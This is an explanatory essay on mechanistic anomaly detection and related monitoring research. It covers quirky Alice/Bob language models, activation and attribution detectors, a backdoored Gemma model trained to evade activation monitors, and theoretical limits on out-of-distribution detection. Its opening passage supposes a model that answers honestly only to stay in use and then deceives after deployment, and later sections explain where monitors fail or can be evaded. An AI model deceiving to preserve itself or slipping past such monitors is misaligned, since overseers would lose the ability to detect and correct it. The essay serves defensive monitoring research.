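An unaltered model can still process a particular input abnormally. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to detect this without a second model. The developer records the model's internals on inputs where they trust its behaviour, then flags any new input for which the model seems to produce its answer differently.

Paul Christiano described the idea in a November 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, which also contains the camera and diamond example. One of his motivating cases is a model that gives accurate predictions during training only because accuracy keeps it in use, then gives false ones after deployment to serve some other goal. Christiano hopes that honest and dishonest answers would come from different mechanisms, even if both involve the same parts of the network. A detector fitted to the honest answers could then flag dishonest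 ones, and the developer could shut the model down and retrain it.

### Unusual text and unusual processing

A model can process a strange input normally or an everyday input abnormally. Christiano gives the example of a character in a story who answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it treats the character as someone who wouldn't know. A detector that examined only the text might find nothing odd in either case.

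Christiano wanted to find an explanation of how the weights produce the normal behaviour, and then check whether that explanation covers the new input. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of such an explanation at the time. Experiments have mostly used a cruder method, which assumes that abnormal processing produces activations unlike the trusted ones. Unusual text can also produce such activations, so these detectors may confuse it with abnormal processing.

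Monitors of this kind began with image classifiers. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) grouped the training images of each class and recorded the lowest and highest value of every monitored neuron in each group. Their monitor rejects a classification unless the new image's values all fall within the ranges of at least one group for the predicted class. It takes less than a millisecond per image. An earlier monitor by Cheng and colleagues, based on Boolean logic, ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Because the *Outside the Box* monitor checks each neuron separately, it can accept a combination of values that never occurred in training. It was designed to detect images of unfamiliar classes, not abnormal processing of familiar ones.

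### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, an AI research group, tests mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" language models. Its researchers fine-tune a model on questions that mention a character. The model learns to answer correctly when the character is Alice, but when it is Bob, the model learns to apply a fixed rule that gives the right answer only some of the time. The detector has to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's using the model's internals.

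In the first version, published in December 2023, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could succeed just by detecting the name in the prompt, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. With the extra names, one of their standard detectors improved only on modular addition.

The *trusted set* contains only Alice-like prompts. It uses four of the names, and its questions come from the easiest quarter of the data. The *test set* contains both kinds of prompt. It uses the other 24 names, and its questions come from the hardest quarter. In one task, the model has to say whether a city's population is above a given number, and smaller numbers count as harder. A good detector should respond only to Bob's rule, not to the new names or harder questions.

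In the *online* setting, the researchers fit the detector on the trusted set alone, so it has to catch an anomaly the first time one occurs. In the *offline* setting, they also use the test inputs, without labels showing which are Bob's. This makes detection easier, especially because Bob's prompts are common in the test set and all follow the same rule. A developer looking for one bad input in a thousand would have fewer anomalous examples to learn from.

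The detectors use three main types of feature:

- **Activations** come from various layers of the model.
- **Attribution** estimates how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributes to the answer. If a is the head's output, ā is its average and L is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", replacing a with ā changes L by about (ā − a)·∂L/∂a.
- **Probe shift** applies the same replacements but estimates their effect on a linear probe, fitted on trusted data to predict the model's answer from one of its inner layers.

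The researchers computed several anomaly scores from these features. One was the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average. Another was the *local outlier factor*, which is high if trusted examples are sparser around an input than around its nearest neighbours. The best offline score, *quantum entropy*, combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data vary most relative to the trusted data.

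### Strong on arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average AUROCs across tasks:

| Features | Score | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
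| Attribution | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | Online | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because EleutherAI's earlier report on the same Mistral experiments gives 0.87 instead of 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. At an AUROC of 0.85, a threshold that flagged 1% of Alice's prompts would catch only about 20% of Bob's, assuming the scores were normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of prompt.

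The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each task, this table gives the average over the online detectors and the result of the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
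| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Squaring was the easiest task on average and the science questions on Llama were the hardest. The best results are optimistic because picking the best detector for each task requires labelled examples of Bob's prompts.

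The science questions had an accidental flaw. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. Alice's test prompts therefore also differed from the trusted ones, and on Llama the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.37, so it usually ranked Alice's prompts as more anomalous than Bob's. Harmless differences between trusted and new inputs can thus reverse a detector's ranking as well as add noise to it.

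A detector can also score highly without detecting abnormal processing. Mistral largely failed to learn different behaviour for Bob in modular addition, yet the best detector still had an AUROC of 0.999. Since Mistral gave hardly any abnormal answers, the detector must have been distinguishing the names or something else about the context. On the other tasks, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. This result would be expected from a detector of abnormal processing, but also from one that only detected Bob-like names.

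### Quirky behaviour that the detectors missed

Llama's results on the non-arithmetic tasks are so poor that it may not have learned Bob's rule at all. In a second update, EleutherAI measured this with a quirkiness coefficient. For each character, the researchers calculated how much higher the model's loss was on the other character's answers than on that character's own. The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences. A negative coefficient means that at least one character didn't behave as intended.

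Llama's coefficient was negative for the science questions, natural language inference and the hemisphere task, so poor detection on those tasks is weak evidence against the methods. But Llama learned to answer differently for Bob in the population and sentiment tasks. This behaviour was weaker than Mistral's but still clear, yet the Mahalanobis distance on activations had AUROCs of only 0.49 and 0.54. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

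The distance between the two contexts' average activations explained the results much better than the model's behaviour did. The researchers measured it at each layer as

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations, added up over every direction. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the difference between the averages accounts for a share S/4 of the total variance, so these limits correspond to 0.25% and 2.5%.

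Llama had less separation than Mistral. The separation of the model's output logits was only weakly related to S, with an R² of 0.09. A developer therefore can't assume that a large change in behaviour will produce a large change in average activations.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. A *normalising flow* is a trained, reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. Scoring inputs by their probability under the flow gave an average AUROC of 0.58 on Llama, while applying the Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations gave 0.74, the same as on the raw ones. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, counting the features active on a new input but on none of the trusted ones. This count also gave 0.74, and its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers.

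The agreement suggests that the choice of outlier score wasn't the main problem. But the researchers trained both the flow and the autoencoder on Llama before its quirky fine-tuning. Tools trained on the fine-tuned model might have represented Bob's rule better.

### Signals from outside the activations

Attribution features sometimes worked on tasks where activations failed. In natural language inference on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.96 for the local outlier factor on attribution features. But attribution features failed on other tasks, and simply combining the two types of feature did not improve results overall.

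Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use losses instead of activations. They sample many slightly different versions of the model's weights and, for each version, record the loss on the model's original answer to the new input and the loss on a set of trusted examples. If the same mechanism produces all the answers, the same changes to the weights should raise and lower these losses together, so they treat a low average correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

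They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a backdoor. The model writes a hostile sentence if the user's biography describes a software engineer, even without naming the profession. The method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.45 for a detector based on reconstruction error. On a second model, which had extra training to hide its backdoor from activation detectors, the method's AUROC was 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance's was 0.66.

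These backdoors are easier to detect than Bob's rule in one important respect, because the abnormal answer is always the same hostile sentence and a simple text search would catch it. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the characters in EleutherAI's quirky models, which is a fairer test. The method needs much more computation than an activation monitor, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a less computationally intensive monitor has already flagged.

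### Could a single direction succeed?

When all the inputs go to one fixed model, b and the recorded age t are constant in the age residual, w·z + b − t. The ranking of inputs from "too young" to "too old" therefore depends only on w·z. The recorded age gives the residual an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance in comparisons between models, but not in comparisons between inputs to the same model, where the age predictor is just one direction in activation space.

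One direction can still beat the full distance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and S is 0.01, the level below which no detector did well. The average activations for Alice and Bob are then √(4,096 × 0.01), or 6.4 standard deviations, apart:

| Score | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the direction from Alice's average to Bob's | Almost 1 |
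| Full Mahalanobis distance from Alice's average | 0.62 |
| Projection onto a typical random direction | 0.53 |

The full distance does badly because it adds up ordinary variation in thousands of irrelevant directions. The best direction works less well on real activations, since much of their variation often lies in a few directions. If all the variation were spread equally over 100 directions, the same S would put the averages only one standard deviation apart, and the best projection would have an AUROC of 0.76.

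EleutherAI's results on Mistral suggest that the choice of directions matters. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in which trusted activations vary most raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76 on sentiment and from 0.57 to 0.67 on natural language inference, but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.75 on the hemisphere task. Quantum entropy, which uses the test inputs to find a promising direction, reached 0.98 on sentiment and 0.81 on natural language inference. Mistral's activations therefore contained much more information about Bob's prompts than the ordinary distance could extract.

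Finding the right direction without examples of the anomaly is harder. The researchers fitted a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that Bob's wrong answers would resemble misconceptions. On Mistral, this probe worked on two factual tasks, with an AUROC of 0.91 for city populations and 0.84 for the hemisphere task, but failed on sentiment (0.52) and addition (0.41).

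A probe for the correct answer might be a better choice. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), earlier work on quirky models showed that linear probes could recover correct answers from activations even when the models' output was wrong. A monitor could raise an alarm when the probe and the output disagree. Unlike a model's age, the output varies from one input to the next, so the comparison adds information. The monitor would still miss cases where Bob's rule gives the right answer.

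An age probe can succeed where the full distance fails only if abnormal processing moves the activations along w by several times the normal spread between inputs, and harder questions and unfamiliar names move them much less. Such directions exist in some models. In the middle layers of Mistral, Alice's and Bob's population questions separated along the direction of greatest variation, while easy and hard questions separated along the direction of second-greatest variation. A probe aligned with the first direction would detect Bob's questions and respond little to difficulty, but fitting a probe to training steps does not guarantee this alignment.

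Johnston and colleagues observed that the models often learned to answer correctly first and to give Bob's different answers later. If the later learning changed activations on Bob's prompts distinctively, an age predictor might assign those prompts an unusual age. A developer could test this by saving checkpoints during quirky fine-tuning, fitting the predictor on Alice's prompts alone, and comparing its predictions for Alice's and Bob's prompts at the final checkpoint. Llama's population and sentiment tasks would be the most informative, because the model learned Bob's rule there and the Mahalanobis distance barely detected it.

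## Does the warning reach beyond the training distribution?

Data is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the data used for fitting. A network and its monitor are usually fitted to different data, so the same input can be out of distribution for one but not the other. Suppose a language model has trained on English and Finnish, but a developer fits a monitor to its activations on English text alone. Finnish text is then out of distribution for the monitor but not for the network.

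It's easy to confuse three questions about such a monitor:

1. Does it flag inputs unlike its own fitting data?
2. Does it flag kinds of fault that nobody planted when testing it?
3. Does it avoid false alarms on harmless novelty?

Suppose the monitor measures how far the model's activations are from those on normal English text. It flags Finnish text, so it does detect unfamiliar inputs, but the alarm is false because the model handles Finnish well. If someone has also trained the model to give a false answer to one English question, the activations on that question may look normal, and the monitor would then miss the fault.

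A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar will also flag harmless novelty. A monitor that judges whole models has the same problem, since the unfamiliar thing may be a harmless new training recipe, or a harmless update like those that raised the false-alarm rates of Shire and Kim's frozen probes.

### A strange input can get an ordinary age

A linear age predictor returns a number for any input, however strange. If μ is the average of the activations used to fit the probe and m is the average age of the checkpoints, the prediction is

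m + w·(z − μ)

Moving z along w changes the prediction at a constant rate without limit, but most strange inputs won't move z far in that direction. In the earlier example, a change of length 1 along w changes the prediction by 40,000 steps, but a change of length 10 in a random direction would typically change it by only about 9,000. That is well within the normal spread of 17,600 steps for a probe with an R² of 0.8.

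If the strange input moves the activations far along w, the probe may predict an impossible age, such as −300,000 steps, and the developer can at least see that something is wrong. A random forest wouldn't give this warning, because it averages the ages of checkpoints in its training data. For a Pythia run, its prediction always lies between 0 and 143,000 steps.

The table shows how the residual can be zero on a strange input and large on a harmless one. A monitor checks single inputs to a model at step 100,000. The layer has two activations, x and y, and the probe predicts 60,000 + 5,000x steps. On ordinary English text, x averages 8 and y averages 0, both with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation. The age alarm goes off when the residual reaches 15,000 steps in either direction, and an alternative alarm goes off when the Mahalanobis distance reaches 4.

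| Input | (x, y) | Predicted age | Age residual | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | (8.5, 0.5) | 102,500 | +2,500 | 0.7 |
| A string of random characters | (8, 30) | 100,000 | 0 | **30** |
| Finnish text that the model handles well | (3, 2) | 75,000 | **−25,000** | **5.4** |
| English question with a planted false answer | (8, 1) | 100,000 | 0 | 1.0 |

Bold figures are alarms. The age monitor does not flag the random characters because they change only y, which the probe does not use. It flags the Finnish text, as might happen if the model had trained on little Finnish and processed it much as a younger checkpoint processes English. Neither alarm detects the planted answer. These numbers are invented, but harmless novelty did mislead a real monitor in tests on EleutherAI's quirky models, where a change in the mix of correct answers made normal science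 questions look more anomalous than Bob's.

A developer can check whether the probe is extrapolating by calculating the input's *leverage*:

h = (z − μ)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹(z − μ)

where Z holds the activations used to fit the ridge probe, after subtracting μ, and λ is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by one less than the number of fitting examples. With a penalty, it also covers directions in which the fitting examples never varied. Moving a distance a along such a direction adds a²/λ to the leverage, although it leaves the predicted age unchanged.

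High leverage means that the prediction is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the input is faulty. The Finnish text would have high leverage too. The developer could treat such cases as "age unknown" and send them to a different test, instead of counting them as normal or raising an alarm.

Fitting several probes and checking whether they disagree is less reliable. Ridge probes fitted on different subsets of the data all give zero weight to directions in which none of the data varied, so their predictions can match exactly even on a very unusual input.

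### No alarm detects every possible fault

Choosing a better score can't solve the problem completely. Suppose the residuals of healthy models follow a normal distribution around zero. One fault raises them by two standard deviations and another lowers them by the same amount. In a third case, a dishonest developer copies the predicted age into the training log, which makes the residual exactly zero. These are the AUROCs of four possible alarms:

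| The alarm flags | Fault that makes models look older | Fault that makes models look younger | Copied training log |
|---|---|---|---|
| High residuals | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Low residuals | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Residuals far from zero | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Residuals close to zero | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Each alarm does no better than chance in at least one column. Any score that differs between healthy models has this limitation, because a fault that only produces scores like those of the least suspicious healthy models will have an AUROC below 0.5.

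Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the limits more formally. In their setting, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n familiar inputs and no novel ones, and has to choose a detector from a given family. They call detection learnable if

E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here R is a detector's average loss on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, and the minimum is over all detectors h in the family. The loss of the detector the algorithm chooses must therefore approach that of the best detector in the family as the algorithm gets more data. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

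If every pair is allowed, no algorithm can do this, except in the trivial case where all the detectors in the family flag the same inputs. One reason is that the same input may come from either source. Catching more novel inputs then means rejecting more familiar ones, and the best compromise depends on novel data the algorithm has never seen.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough. Detection remains unlearnable if the family meets three conditions:

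- For every input, at least one detector in the family flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.
- The family has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way.

In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't just in choosing a threshold.

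When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors is flexible enough. The detector can then flag anything it hasn't seen before. With 1,000 possible inputs and a million familiar examples, it would wrongly flag at most about 0.04% of new familiar inputs on average. This helps little with monitoring activations, because a layer with 2,048 activations stored in 16 bits each has 2^32,768 possible states, and no developer could sample more than a tiny fraction of them.

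A more useful result covers cases where the number of possible familiar distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single detector can be nearly the best on the familiar data and, at the same time, nearly the best against every novel distribution under consideration. (The theorem also assumes that the inputs are bounded.)

Suppose an age monitor gives residuals between −15,000 and 15,000 steps for healthy models, and either −40,000 or +40,000 for faulty ones. An alarm that flags only residuals below some limit can't detect both faults without flagging every healthy model. An alarm that flags residuals larger than 20,000 in either direction detects both and raises no false alarms. So the developer can make detection possible by choosing a suitable family of alarms, but only if they know something about the faults.

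*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one bound hold in every case, so some cases can need more data than others. This turns several of the negative results into positive ones, but detection can still be impossible even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap.

The theorems cover every possible novel distribution, including many that would never occur in practice, but training accidents have a limited number of causes, such as a corrupted file, a bad batch of data or a learning rate set too high. If most of these accidents leave a model resembling an earlier checkpoint, an age monitor could detect some that nobody had thought to test. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images if the novel ones clearly differ from the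 familiar ones in both subject and style.

The reply is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for changes that the monitor misses. Deliberately altered models can pass ordinary checks. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found that checks on clean data did not reliably separate altered models from clean ones.

### What common detectors measure

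Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They studied detectors meant to flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Some measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measurement directly shows whether the input came from a different source.

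Distance fails to flag novel inputs if the classifier never needed to learn what makes them different. When an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier's activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. An age predictor fitted only on healthy models has a similar weakness.

A classifier's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input comes from outside its training distribution. Photographs that contain several objects make a classifier unsure, even if they come from the same collection as its training data. Uncertainty distinguished these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about images of striped textures, which they had never trained on, as about familiar images.

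Even if the activations contain the difference, the detector still has to find it. The researchers used novel images to choose which principal components to keep, and this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others. A developer who tunes a monitor to detect one planted fault could likewise make it worse at detecting other faults.

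Larger models helped but did not eliminate the errors. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by fitting a linear classifier on both familiar and novel images, though a real detector would have no novel images to train on. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar classes. A nonlinear classifier might have reduced this error, so calling it irreducible, as Li and colleagues do, is too strong.

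Training a model on examples of novel inputs mainly helps it detect similar ones. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A monitor trained on planted faults could similarly miss faults that don't resemble them.

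Some of the failures in the study matter less for a monitor meant to detect faults. In one experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the uncertainty-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count these as misses, but SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly, and those pairs would not have needed an alarm.

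The researchers stress that users often want a model to cope with mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, instead of flagging them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outliers, it got better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar class, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by over 10%.

### Forecasting transfer from familiar images

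Measurements on familiar data can still help predict performance on unfamiliar data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for properties of a network's activations that predict how well it will transfer to new classes of image. They used activations from the last layer before classification and treated each class's activations as a cloud of points.

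Their two main measurements are *effective dimension* and *utility*. Effective dimension resembles the participation ratio of a cloud, but gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that falls if the network compresses a cloud without making the classes easier to separate. The two are related by

N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²))

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension, Ψ is the utility and R is the spread within a class relative to its centre. N measures how hard the classes are to separate. It is the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the clouds and still separate them with a linear boundary at least half the time.

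Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while varying the design, learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All the networks classified between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier on its activations for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They report that effective dimension on CIFAR-10 images correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-100 in five types of network, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.95. They suggest that networks with a low dimension have specialised too much, keeping only the few features needed for CIFAR-10.

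They then applied this to 20 public network designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the large image collection used as the familiar data. They predicted that the weights with higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the differences were too small. On nine other image datasets, these predictions were right in 73.02% of cases, while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%.

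The comparison with accuracy is less impressive than it looks because accuracy always favours the newer weights, which usually transferred worse. Choosing the opposite would have been right more often than not. The two percentages also seem to cover different cases. The warning's 73.02% is 92 correct predictions out of 126, for 14 designs on nine datasets, while accuracy's 37.22% matches 67 out of 180, which would cover all 20 designs.

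| Rule for choosing weights | Correct choices out of the same 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73.0% |
| Always the older weights | 85 | 67.5% |
| Always the newer weights, as accuracy recommends | 40 | 31.7% |

The older and newer weights tied in one case. The geometric rule beat always choosing the older weights on only one design, a Wide ResNet, where it favoured the newer weights and was right on eight of nine datasets. Eight of the other designs are closely related RegNets, so the 126 cases are far from independent. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence that the geometry itself matters.

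The best predictor also depends on the kind of novelty. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of familiar classes, the researchers found that ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best. The same measurement can also mean different things at different stages of training, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalise badly. A developer using these measurements in a monitor would therefore have to compare models at a similar stage, as an age monitor does.

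Chou and colleagues' method ranks models, not individual inputs. It has no alarm threshold, so the study can't show how often it would flag a healthy model.

### Detecting a classifier's mistakes

Evidence about single inputs is weaker. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) trains a detector to predict when an image classifier will be wrong. The detector treats the activations at five points in the classifier as signals and uses their frequencies, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance.

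The motivating idea is that the frequencies change more between layers when the classifier makes a mistake. The average change was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 for both. If the values are normally distributed, this measurement alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.54.

The full detector did much better in two of its three training runs. Its AUROC was 0.909 with the first random seed, 0.962 with the second and 0.5, which is chance, with the third. In a test with the first seed, removing the frequency measurements raised the AUROC to 0.958, so they may not be what makes the detector work. But the two versions trained for different lengths of time, which makes the comparison unreliable.

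These results don't show that the detector works under new conditions. Its training data included rotated, shifted, noisy and adversarially altered images, but the test used only the classifier's natural mistakes on CIFAR-10. Training also used natural mistakes from the same validation set as the test, and the paper doesn't describe a split between the two. The detector's AUROC was 0.519 on a smaller network, and preliminary experiments on CIFAR-100 were inconclusive. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of only 0.505, which is surprising for a network that is right 94% of the time and may indicate a problem with the evaluation.

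### Shifts that show up only in groups

Detecting that a whole group of inputs has changed may be easier than judging each input separately. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how differently a network processes different classes of image. They multiplied each activation by the weights that carry it to the next layer, recorded which products were unusually large, and compared how often large products occurred in each class.

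On ImageNet-R, a collection of stylised versions of familiar objects, the average difference between classes was much smaller than on ordinary photographs:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Stylised images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 72% |

Stylised images of a class were usually closer to photographs of the same class than photographs of different classes were to each other. A detector that flags only inputs far from familiar ones could therefore miss the change from photographs to stylised images. Similar comparisons based on activations alone gave inconsistent results, so a monitor that uses only activations might not reproduce the finding.

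Khaitan and Banerjee present their measure as a way to diagnose a model's robustness and don't claim it can replace detectors for single inputs. The measure also requires many labeled images of each class, which a developer often won't have for inputs from users.
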